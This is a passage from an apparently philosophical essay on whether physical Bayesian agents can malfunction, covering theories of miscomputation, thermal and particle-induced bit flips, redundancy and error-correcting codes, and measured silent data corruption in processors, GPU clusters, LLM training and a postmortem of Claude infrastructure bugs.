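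Dewhurst reports in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020) that Piccinini lists five standards by which a computation can go wrong: the designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint, what the manufacturer actually built, the program, and the correct way to use the system. These standards can conflict. If the designer wanted the agent to have a prior of 0.01 but wrote 0.5 in the blueprint, an agent that starts from 0.5 matches the blueprint but not the designer's intentions.

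For repairs, it helps to separate three sources of error. Each of them could produce the reading of 0.91:

- A memory cell loses the prior. This is a physical fault, and a new cell fixes it. Other copies of the agent are fine.
- The specification requires 0.01, but a programmer types 0.5. This is a faulty program. Every copy reports 0.91, and new hardware won't help.
- The specification itself requires 0.5, because an analyst took the figure from a report on worn-out machines. The program and the hardware both do what the specification requires, so the agent would pass any test based on it.

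Only the dead cell is what Turing called an error of functioning. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the other two as errors of design. They count both kinds of error as miscomputations, so on their view malfunction is only one type of miscomputation.

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. They use "dysfunction" for an object that does its job less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its kind, such as a car's starter motor with missing teeth. They use "misfunction" for an object that does its job but has a harmful, avoidable side effect, such as a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

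We make both judgements about a single object by comparing it with normal objects of the same kind. But all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so none can perform worse than the others unless the hardware fails. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file name that Windows needed to start up, and thousands of computers failed to start. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so Floridi and colleagues blame its design.

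They think that if someone meant to write a program that multiplies two numbers but wrote one that adds them, we should, strictly, judge each copy by whether it adds correctly. By the same reasoning, an alarm agent whose programmer typed 0.5 by mistake works perfectly when it reports 0.91. This is a reasonable way to assign blame between the programmer and the machine, but it is less useful to the factory owner, who has stopped production to replace a part that wasn't faulty.

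Dewhurst argues that even hardware faults don't cause miscomputation. His example is an AND gate, a component that should give a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. Its sensitivity drifts until it gives a high voltage when either input is high, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned. But a gate's output depends on its input voltages and physical structure, not on what its designer wanted. The structure has changed, so in his view the gate now computes a different function correctly.

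The alarm agent's response to the ringing fits this description, since the agent applied the right rule to the wrong prior. On Dewhurst's view, the loss of the prior is still a fault, but in the hardware rather than the computation.

Whether miscomputation is possible depends on how we define computing. In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir pose a dilemma for accounts that define it by a norm (a standard for what the system should do). If the norm is to compute one specific function, a system that deviates from it isn't computing, and so isn't miscomputing. If the norm is just to compute some function, a system that computes the wrong one still meets the norm.

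Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, offers a solution by separating what a system computes from what it should compute. The system's internal organisation determines what it computes, while something outside the system, such as a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history, determines what it should compute. Part of a brain miscomputes if the animal's fitness requires it to compute one function and a lesion makes it compute another. A computer with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it computes nothing. Tucker allows that two people may intend different functions for the same device, which could then miscompute by one person's standard but not by the other's.

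Tucker's account handles lasting damage better than brief glitches. For simplicity, he assumes that a system always behaves as its internal organisation disposes it to. A stray particle that corrupts one calculation and leaves no damage doesn't fit this assumption well, because it is unclear whether the system's organisation changed for a microsecond or stayed the same while something interfered.

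Still, the separation is useful for Neth's claim that any physical agent might fail to conditionalize. Whether an agent conditionalized on some occasion doesn't depend on what anyone intended. To check, we need to know which physical states stand for which credences, which raises Kripke's problem again. But once we settle on an interpretation, the agent's next state may or may not be the one the rule requires. Neth's claim therefore doesn't depend on how the dispute about malfunction is resolved, although calling the failure a "malfunction", as his footnote does, requires a standard from outside the agent.

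### A network whose rule nobody wrote

The designer's intention is a less precise guide for a trained neural network. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. They don't write the rule the finished network uses to get from evidence to an answer. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) argue that a trained model therefore has no functional specification of its own. Its function emerges when the training procedure runs on a particular dataset, so they treat the data, the procedure and the resulting model as one system.

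Suppose engineers replace the alarm agent with a network trained on 10,000 past checks. The part was faulty in 100 of these checks, and the alarm rang in 90 of them. The part was sound in the other 9,900, and the alarm rang in 891 of them. For each check, the training procedure penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the credence it gave to the part's actual condition. For the checks where the alarm rang, the average penalty is lowest when the network's credence in a fault equals the share of those checks in which the part was faulty, which is 90/981, or about 0.092. A well-trained network would give this answer even though nobody programmed in a prior or Bayes's theorem.

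Now suppose the engineers used records from a repair shop, where half the parts are faulty. Of 5,000 faulty parts, 4,500 set off the alarm, as did 450 of 5,000 sound ones. Faulty parts now account for 4,500 of the 4,950 alarms, and the same procedure produces a network that outputs 0.91.

Whether this network malfunctions depends on the standard. One possible standard is the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. The repair-shop network reaches the minimum, so it meets this standard. Most real networks never do, so someone has to decide how far above the minimum a network may be before it counts as malfunctioning. Buda and colleagues describe setting a limit on the distance between the network's outputs and a reference distribution. But the reference could be the training data, the real world or what the designer considers ideal.

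The training objective also fails to determine many of a network's answers. Buda and colleagues note that models with equally good test results can give contradictory outputs on particular inputs. If the alarm only buzzes faintly, which never happened in the records, one network might report 0.09 and another 0.5, and the objective would give no reason to prefer either. This is much like the puzzle about quaddition, since any finite set of training records fits many functions.

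Another possible standard is a written specification, for example that the network's credences must match the fault rates in this factory to within 0.02. The repair-shop network does not meet this specification. Buda and colleagues would call this an error of design, because the flaw lay in the training data. A specification can also cover the reasons for an answer. Buda and colleagues cite a network that often told wolves from dogs correctly, but did so partly by relying on snow in the background. They call this an error of justification. The training objective would not have revealed it, because the wolves in the training pictures often stood in snow, so the snow did help to identify them.

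The mathematical function given by the weights is the most exact standard. An engineer can run the same weights on another computer and compare the results, allowing for small differences in rounding. Some networks, such as image generators, choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can produce different pictures. The engineer must then either repeat the same random choices or compare many outputs, since one unusual picture doesn't prove a malfunction.

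The engineer must also use a saved copy of the weights as the standard. If a memory error alters the stored weights and the engineer uses the altered weights as the standard, the error no longer counts as a fault, as with Dewhurst's AND gate.

| What happened | Training objective | Specification | Saved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory error changes the output from 0.092 to 0.91 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
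| Training ended too early and left the output at 0.3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Repair-shop records led to an output of 0.91 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The output is 0.092, but the specification wrongly requires 0.91 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Only the saved weights distinguish the memory error from bad training. No standard in the table distinguishes the repair-shop network from the good network with a bad specification. That requires checking the specification against the real fault rate in the factory.

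None of these standards requires conditionalization unless someone writes it into the specification. A network trained on the factory's records will come close to the right posterior in cases like those in the records. In other cases it may give a different answer, even when the hardware is flawless and the weights haven't changed since training. A test of the hardware therefore can't show that a trained network conditionalizes.

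## Can engineering remove the possibility of failure?

Engineers can make hardware failures as rare as their budget allows, but nobody knows how to make their probability zero. A memory that holds a credence is a physical object at some temperature, and heat keeps its parts in random motion. Making each part harder to disturb and adding spare parts both work very well, but neither method prevents every failure.

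### What can change a stored bit

A computer stores numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A device that holds a bit has two stable states with an energy barrier between them, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill in the middle. Thermal motion occasionally gives the device enough energy to cross the barrier, and the bit flips. Bandyopadhyay, in *Energy dissipation in spintronic digital switches*, puts the probability at about

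p = exp(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so that kT measures the typical energy of thermal motion. The formula ignores quantum tunnelling, which lets a device get through the barrier without climbing it. If the barrier is 40kT high, which is about one electronvolt at room temperature, p is about 4 in 10^18 per attempt.

Whether that is small enough depends on the number of attempts. Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, considers a processor with a billion gates, the components that combine bits, running at 10 gigahertz for about three years. It performs about 10^27 gate operations. If each operation is one attempt, a barrier of 40kT allows about forty errors a second. A barrier of 62kT allows about one error in three years, and at 80kT the chance of even one error in that time is about one in 55 million. Raising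 the barrier makes errors much rarer but cannot rule them out, because exp(−E/kT) is above zero for every finite E.

Ordinary chips are well protected against bit flips caused by heat. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, modelled a bit made from standard transistors, electron by electron, and found that the typical time before a thermal flip grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. Ignoring constants, a bit that lasts e^10 units of time at one voltage would last e^40 at twice that voltage. They had to study voltages just above the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature) because flips at higher voltages are too rare to compute, whereas ordinary logic runs at around thirty times the thermal voltage. Their model leaves out other kinds of noise found in real devices, such as the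 sudden jumps that occur when a defect traps an electron.

*Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) derives a lower limit of exp(−Δσ/k) on the probability of a thermal error when switching a bit, where Δσ is the entropy that the switching produces. Switching a bit with no chance of error would therefore produce infinite entropy. In *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, Frank (2017) warns that nobody has rigorously proved, in general, the familiar rule that reliable computing needs signals well above the thermal noise. He suggests an alternative in which signals fluctuate chaotically and their long-run averages carry the answer. In his simulation of a gate that should have output 0, the average was 0.0017. This design might save energy, but it doesn't rule out errors either, because averages of fluctuating signals can still stray from the correct value.

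High-energy particles can also cause errors by penetrating the electronics of an aircraft or satellite and flipping a bit (SIDC, *Single Event Upset*). On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 suffered an upset at 35,000 feet that left 22 people with minor injuries (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). Airbus concluded that a recent software release had made a flight-control computer susceptible to flipped bits. It warned that about 6,000 jets might be affected (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*).

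The evidence for a particle strike is indirect. Investigators inferred it by ruling out every other scenario, and the official American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote. Airbus spoke of "intense solar radiation", but Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* (2025) disputes that there was a solar event at the time. A particle can flip a bit without damaging the chip, which leaves little to find afterwards. The remedy included going back to an older version of the software. That would not stop particles from flipping bits, so presumably the older version coped better with a flipped bit.

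Defects and wear are more ordinary causes of failure. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, distinguishes gates that don't work at all from gates that usually work but sometimes fail, and notes that components become more error-prone as manufacturers approach the physical limits of miniaturisation. In lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann said he expected the probability of failure to vary between components and over time. Manufacturers can test for defects, and owners can replace old parts, so these causes seem easier to reduce than heat. But a test can miss a defect, and a part can wear out before its owner replaces it.

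### One flipped bit in the alarm agent

Suppose the alarm agent stores only its prior that the part is faulty, 0.01, and subtracts it from 1 to get its credence that the part is sound. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent of a power of two, and 23 for the digits. In this format, 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^−7. The computer adds 127 to the exponent, −7, and stores the result, 120, as 01111000.

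If the sixth of those eight bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 124 and the prior becomes sixteen times as large, 0.16. When the alarm rings, the agent multiplies and divides correctly:

0.16 × 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.09) = 0.144 / 0.2196 ≈ 0.66

The healthy agent would have arrived at about 0.09, so the flip takes the credence past the 0.2 cut-off for replacing the part. As with the lost prior, nothing looks wrong, since 0.16 is an ordinary credence. Engineers call this silent data corruption, a hardware error that changes a result without triggering an error report.

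If the first exponent bit flips instead, the prior becomes about 3.4 × 10^36, and the formula gives a posterior of about 1.11. A range check, which rejects any credence below 0 or above 1, catches this error. It also catches a flipped sign bit, which turns the prior into −0.01.

The range check misses the other 30 possible flips. Two of them raise the prior, to 0.04 and 0.16, and either value would make the agent replace the part after one alarm. The remaining 28 don't change that decision, although one shrinks the prior to about 5 × 10^−22, and the agent would then need more than twenty alarms in a row before it took a fault seriously. A stricter check that rejected every prior above 0.1 would catch the 0.16, but it would also reject a correct prior for a badly worn machine.

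### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's lectures asked how reliable a machine can be if all its components sometimes fail. He assumed that each component errs with a small probability ε every time it operates, independently of everything else. His first example was a memory that keeps a bit by passing it again and again through one such component. After s passes, the probability that the bit is still right is

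1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)^s

If ε is one in a million, this falls to about 57 percent after a million passes, little better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) makes the general point that stored information decays and "must be actively maintained".

One way to maintain it is to run three copies of the machine and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Let each copy be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the copy that is right. All three are wrong with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

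3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.001 the formula gives about 3 in a million, so tripling the hardware reduces the chance of a wrong answer by a factor of more than 300. The benefit disappears at p = 0.5, where the formula also gives 0.5.

This calculation assumes a perfect vote-counter, but the counter is a physical component too. Call the majority's error probability M and let the counter err with probability ε. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the counter works, or if the majority is right and the counter errs:

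M(1 − ε) + (1 − M)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)M

If the counter is as unreliable as the copies, with ε = 0.001, the output is wrong with probability 0.001003, which is very slightly worse than a single copy. Von Neumann pointed out that, in general, an output cannot be more reliable than the last component that produces it. Voting therefore helps when the copies are complicated and the counter is simple, since a simple device usually has fewer ways to fail.

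Long computations are harder to protect. A vote suppresses errors because all three of its inputs should be the same. Elsewhere in a computation, components combine inputs that may properly differ, and one wrong input can spoil the output. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes, so that each vote undid the damage of a computing step. For the errors to stay under control, η must satisfy

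ε + 3 × [ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)] ≤ η

He found that this has a usable solution only if ε is below about 0.0073. With ε at 0.0041, he could hold the error at 2 percent however long the computation. But each further step roughly triples the number of components, so a calculation with 160 steps in a row would need about 2 × 10^76 of them, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

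His better method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7 percent are. After each operation, extra components shuffle the wires and push the bundle back towards all on or all off. With components that err once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails about 3 percent of the time. A later editor recalculated the failure rate as about 3 in 10 billion for 10,000 wires and about 1 in 10^18 for 20,000. The designer can make the result as reliable as they like because no single wire carries the answer. But if the alarm agent has to stop the machine with one switch, the reliability of its action again depends on that one component.

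Von Neumann also applied the method to the brain. He supposed that it has 10^13 basic components, each operating ten times a second, and that it makes a serious error once in 10,000 years. On these assumptions, it would need bundles of about 28,000 lines. He guessed the error rate on the grounds that people don't ordinarily observe such errors, and he warned against taking the model for the real nervous system.

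Later researchers found out how much noise other designs can tolerate. The sharpest results are for formulas, which are circuits whose gates each have a single output wire. Unger proved that formulas with two-input gates can compute every function reliably only if the gates' error rate is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 percent. For gates with an odd number of inputs k, he reports a limit due to William Evans and Leonard Schulman:

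1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C)

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1. With three inputs C is 2, and the limit is 1/6.

| Design | Error rate per component must be below |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann's triple voting | 0.73% |
| Von Neumann's multiplexing | 1.07% |
| Formulas with 2-input gates | 8.86% |
| Formulas with 3-input gates | 16.67% |
| Formulas with 5-input gates | 23.33% |

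When noise is at or above the limit for two-input gates, a formula of any size can do noticeably better than guessing only on functions that depend on a limited number of inputs. Unger conjectures that the same limit holds for circuits in general. The thermal error rate of a transistor with a 40kT barrier is far below every limit in the table, so thermal noise doesn't prevent reliable computing. "Reliable" here means that the noisy circuit simulates a perfect one with a bounded probability of error, as *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes von Neumann's result. The designer can make that bound very small, but not zero.

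All these figures also assume that errors are independent, which von Neumann himself called unrealistic. Suppose that once in 100,000 runs a dip in the power supply corrupts every copy of the alarm agent in the same way. Independent errors cause a three-way vote to fail about 3 times in a million runs, and the power dip adds another 10. Going from three copies to five reduces the failure rate from independent errors to about 1 in 100 million but does not change the 10 in a million from the power dip. Separate power supplies would help with the dip but not with a mistyped prior, which every copy would share.

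### Codes and processors that disagree

Storing everything three times is wasteful, so computer memories usually use error-correcting codes. For example, to protect four data bits a, b, c and d, the computer adds three check bits, which record whether the number of ones is odd or even among a, b and d; among a, c and d; and among b, c and d. If a flips, the first two checks fail and the third passes. No other single flip gives that pattern, so the computer can flip a back. Such a code would restore the alarm agent's prior to 0.01 after any one of the 32 flips.

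The code can fail when two bits flip. If a and b both flip, the group a, b, d contains two changes, so its check passes, while the other two checks fail. A single flip of c would give the same pattern. The computer therefore flips c, which leaves three wrong data bits and no detected error. Adding another check bit lets it detect double flips, but larger combinations can still cause undetected errors. A code also protects only what the computer has encoded. If a faulty multiplier produces 0.66 and the computer then stores that number, the code will preserve the wrong answer.

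Voting raises a further difficulty when no trusted component counts the votes and the processors must agree by exchanging messages, because a faulty processor may report different values to different processors. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 thought experiment by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack a city. In *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, Miller (2022) applies the idea to inconsistent beliefs and stresses that it covers ordinary hardware faults as well as malice. He also distinguishes Byzantine faults from Byzantine failures, in which processors that need to agree cannot. A fault that the system detects and corrects does not become a failure.

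Three processors are too few to cope with one such fault. Suppose the first reads the alarm and sends the reading to the other two, which must adopt it if the first is sound. The second receives "ringing", but the third reports having received "silent". The second cannot determine which of the other two is faulty, and since the first may be sound, it must adopt "ringing". If the first is in fact faulty and sent "silent" to the third, the third must adopt "silent" for the same reason. The two sound processors then disagree about whether the alarm is ringing.

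A fourth processor solves the problem. The first sends its reading to the other three, which exchange the values they received and take the majority. If the first is faulty and sends "ringing", "ringing" and "silent", the other three all have the same three reports and agree on "ringing". If one of the receivers is faulty instead, each working receiver still has two correct reports out of three. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that tolerating t faulty processors requires at least 3t + 1 in total, so tolerating two requires seven. This requirement does not apply if processors can sign their messages so that others can detect a forgery.

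The guarantee no longer holds when more than t processors are faulty. If each of four processors has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, at least two will be faulty about 6 times in a million. With seven processors, three or more will be faulty about 3.5 times in 100 million.

### Three senses of "can fail"

The thesis that *any* physically realised agent can malfunction covers even agents with all of this protection. Whether it is true of them depends on what "can" means.

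The claim that any physical agent may fail could mean that failure is physically possible, and physics strongly supports this reading. If every copy of a component can fail, and nothing stops the copies from failing at the same time, then they can all fail together. If n copies fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that they all fail is p^n, which shrinks very quickly as n grows but never reaches zero. An exception would need an infinitely high energy barrier, or a mechanism that made joint failure impossible and whose own parts could not fail. Cooling the agent lowers the thermal error rate, but no agent can reach absolute zero, and tunnelling could cause errors even there.

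The strongest evidence concerns known kinds of hardware, and the most general bound concerns the switching of single bits, so neither proves that every possible physical system can fail. It would still be surprising if a very different device could not fail, since its beliefs would also have to depend on physical states that something could disturb. It therefore seems plausible that any physical agent can fail, but calling this necessary would be too strong.

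"Can fail" may instead mean "fails often enough to matter". The physics of heat doesn't support that claim about agents in general. The same formula gives forty errors a second at 40kT and almost certainly none in three years at 80kT, so how often an agent fails depends on how engineers built it and where it operates. Particle strikes, wear and design errors probably matter more than heat in a well-built computer, and only records of real machines can show how often these cause failures.

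The expression may also mean that the agent should give some positive credence to its own failure. Physics alone cannot establish that it should, because an agent that had never heard of thermal noise might have no evidence about its chance of malfunctioning. Even for an agent that knows the physics, some principle has to connect chances with credences.

The 32-bit format also creates a practical obstacle, because it rounds any number between about 0.99999997 and 1 up to exactly 1. If an agent calculated a failure probability of 4 in 10^18 and then used this format to store its credence that it would update correctly, it would record complete certainty. It could avoid this by storing the probability of failure instead, since the format can represent very small numbers accurately.

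## How often do real computers, AI systems and brains fail in this way?

In large data centres, roughly one processor in a thousand sometimes miscalculates without reporting an error. The usual cause is a defect or wear in the processor, not heat or a stray particle. Software errors are harder to count, but a single one can affect a large share of a system's users. People and language models depart from Bayes's theorem far more often than processors miscalculate, although many of these departures aren't malfunctions.

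### Processors that get arithmetic wrong

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests on hundreds of thousands of the company's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives a later figure from Meta of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

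One of these processors caused files to go missing from a database. A program that decompressed stored files first calculated each file's size so that it could skip empty ones. The calculation used a function that raises numbers to powers. On core 59 of the processor (a core is a part that runs programs independently of the others), the function gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which should be 156. The program therefore treated files with contents as empty and skipped them. An application that needed those files failed, but the machine's logs recorded no error.

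The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. Other errors were less obvious than a zero. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports that the core gave 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1^107. Once the engineers had confined the program to core 59, the same input produced the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote among three runs on that core would not have caught the error.

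Google's engineers found the same problem. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, calls the faulty cores "mercurial" and describes them as extremely rare, but common enough in a large fleet to cause noticeable disruption. They keep running, although most system software assumes that a broken processor will stop working. The defect may affect only one component of the core, so a small change to a program can make the program much more or less reliable by changing how often it uses that component.

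### Faults during AI training

Companies train large language models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) for weeks or months, so even rare faults turn up regularly. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitored training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The software ran quick checks and repeated any suspicious calculation to see whether the result changed. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. Once it was in use, other methods found only one further case.

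That is one detected incident for every 1.9 million GPU-hours. On average, a single GPU would run for about 220 years between incidents, while a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. Other companies' figures are similar. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. It also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The true rates are probably higher, since some errors go undetected.

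The average is misleading for any particular GPU, because a few defective ones cause most of the errors. All the corruption that Lei and colleagues detected came from lasting faults that recurred on the same devices. Suppose that 999 agents out of a thousand run on perfect hardware and one runs on a chip that spoils one update in a thousand. Over a million updates each, the agent on the faulty chip would fail about a thousand times and the others would never fail. If every agent instead failed independently at the average rate of one in a million, each would probably fail at least once.

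Defective GPUs also vary widely in how often they fail. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters by replaying the exact work that had first exposed each fault. The share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100 percent to one in a hundred million. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix multiplication, which they ran 920,000 times. They estimated an error rate of 2 in a billion, presumably per number calculated, since each run calculates many numbers. When the right answer was −8.58 × 10^20, the GPU sometimes gave a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

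Zheng and colleagues found that tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the GPU faults, while 40 percent appeared about a year afterwards. A GPU that had begun to make errors usually made more of them over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits that do the calculating. Error-correcting codes didn't help, because they protect memory and these faults were elsewhere.

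Estimates of how many faulty GPUs the standard tests catch differ even within ByteDance. Lei and colleagues say Nvidia's diagnostic software catches about 70 percent, whereas Zheng and colleagues say synthetic stress tests catch less than 40 percent. They may be describing different tests. Both groups say tests miss faults because an error may appear only with particular numbers, as it did on core 59. Meta (2025) adds that errors depend on voltage, temperature and age, and that no one can test every possible input.

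### What a faulty chip does to a model

Ma and colleagues measured how much damage these errors do. They obtained fifteen servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption, paired each with a healthy server, and trained identical models on both at the same time. All the healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

The researchers first compared individual calculations, correcting each error before it could spread. Three of the fifteen servers made no errors in this test. The worst server got about 2.9 percent of the numbers wrong in one kind of calculation. Some wrong values were trillions of times too large.

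These errors had much less effect on each training step as a whole. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust the model's weights. On the worst server, the error was never more than 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. One number in a gradient can be badly wrong without changing the whole gradient much, because the gradient combines so many calculations.

As small uncorrected errors built up, the faulty servers' models drifted away from the healthy ones, although their training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed almost identical. One server made no errors for 450 steps, but its model then drifted about as fast as most of the others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only has to nudge training onto a different path, and training itself then drives the models apart.

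The researchers also trained an existing model, Mistral 7B, further on question-answering tasks. Models from most of the faulty servers scored about as well as the one from the healthy server. They answered some questions differently from the healthy server's model, but no more often than a model trained on the same data in another order did. But on a reading test called CosmosQA, the healthy server's model scored about 91 percent and the model from server 6 scored zero, because its loss had jumped near the end of training. Models on some other servers had similar jumps but recovered because training continued for long enough afterwards.

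The study was small, and it trained each model entirely on one server, which makes faults more visible than in a run spread over thousands. Measurement also reduced the errors, because comparing every calculation slowed the servers down and a less busy chip makes fewer errors. One server made errors only occasionally under the closest monitoring, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the researchers checked less often.

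A fault during training, unlike one during use, alters weights that become part of the finished model. Any working computer will then run that model correctly, so comparing the running model with its saved weights won't reveal the fault.

Other researchers create errors deliberately to study their effects. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, did this while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors caused brief jumps in the loss and others caused lasting changes in the weights, but repeating the latest training step whenever they detected a harmful error largely prevented the damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that among errors that occurred while the model was processing text, the lasting deviations came from those in the calculations that determine which earlier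 words the model should draw on.

Errors can also occur while a trained model is answering. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) simulates flipped bits in a model's stored weights. A flip can turn a weight into infinity or an invalid number, which then spreads through later calculations and can make the output incoherent or end it abruptly. A user would probably notice that, but flips can also make the meaning of the text drift, which is harder to spot. Experiments like these show what an error does, but not how often errors occur in practice, because the experimenter sets the error rate.

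### From a compiler error to the wrong word

Working hardware can also produce wrong output. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. One was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one, usually from a shortlist of the most probable. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, but the Google chips it was running on worked most naturally with 32 bits. To save time, the compiler converted only some of the steps to 32 bits, so two steps could give different results for which token was the most probable.

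A simplified example shows how a token could get lost. Near 0.4, the numbers that the 16-bit format can store are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004. Suppose one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4008, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. Neither token qualifies, so even the most probable one is discarded.

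In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for tokens that occasionally went missing. In August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast routine for finding the most probable tokens was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for some workloads it returned completely wrong results.

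Suppose the alarm agent is a language model that has to answer "faulty" or "sound" after the alarm rings. It gives "faulty" a probability of 0.092 and "sound" 0.908. If the routine drops "sound", the model answers "faulty". Anyone judging the agent by its output would conclude that it had neglected the prior, although it had calculated the posterior correctly.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared depended on things that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast routine with an exact one.

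Another of the three bugs occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests to Sonnet 4.

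Engineers can struggle to tell whether hardware or software caused a failure. Bronson's *Core dump epidemiology* describes crashes in a system that ChatGPT uses to search for information. OpenAI's engineers at first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. When they sorted a year's worth of crash records, they found two separate problems, one of which was a processor that silently corrupted its record of where it was in a program. Weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce this fault, but the crashes stopped once the engineers took the machine out of service.

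The other problem was an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. It caused a crash only if a signal arrived within a particular tenth of a nanosecond while the program was handling an error. Signals came about every hundredth of a second, so each error had roughly a one in 100 million chance of causing a crash. But an overloaded machine could handle 10,000 such errors a second, enough to cause a crash about every three hours.

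### Chips that compute Bayes's theorem

A few research groups have built chips designed only to apply Bayes's theorem. If one of these chips gives the wrong posterior, it has clearly malfunctioned, because its designers intended it to follow the theorem.

*A Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (2021) describes a machine that stores its likelihoods (the figures corresponding to the alarm's 0.9 and 0.09) in memristors, components that hold information as a level of electrical resistance. Memristors are prone to errors, but the usual error-correcting circuits would have used more space and energy than the rest of the chip, because every small block of memory would have needed its own. The designers instead used two memristors for each bit and had the chip compare them. Earlier work had found that this reduces errors about as well as a standard error-correcting code with the same number of memristors.

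*The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (2024) uses simulated rather than measured errors to test how much the remaining errors affect gesture recognition and sleep-stage identification. Accuracy held up well as the simulated error rate increased, because several observations often carry the same information and one corrupted likelihood has little influence.

The number format also affected how well the machines tolerated errors. The logarithmic machine stores the logarithms of likelihoods, so it can add where the older design has to multiply. A flipped bit in an ordinary number adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but a flipped bit in a logarithm multiplies or divides the likelihood. This does more harm on average, so the older machine tolerated errors better. Both machines are classifiers, so they only have to rank the right answer first, and an agent that bets or plans with the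 exact posterior would tolerate less error.

### Noise and bias in people

When making a judgement, people sometimes misperceive the evidence, combine it badly, or press the wrong button. In 2016, Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues published an experiment designed to separate these kinds of error. According to the review *Noise in Cognition*, people saw a series of striped patterns, each a clue to the right answer, and had to combine the clues. The experimenters varied the number of clues and the number of possible answers.

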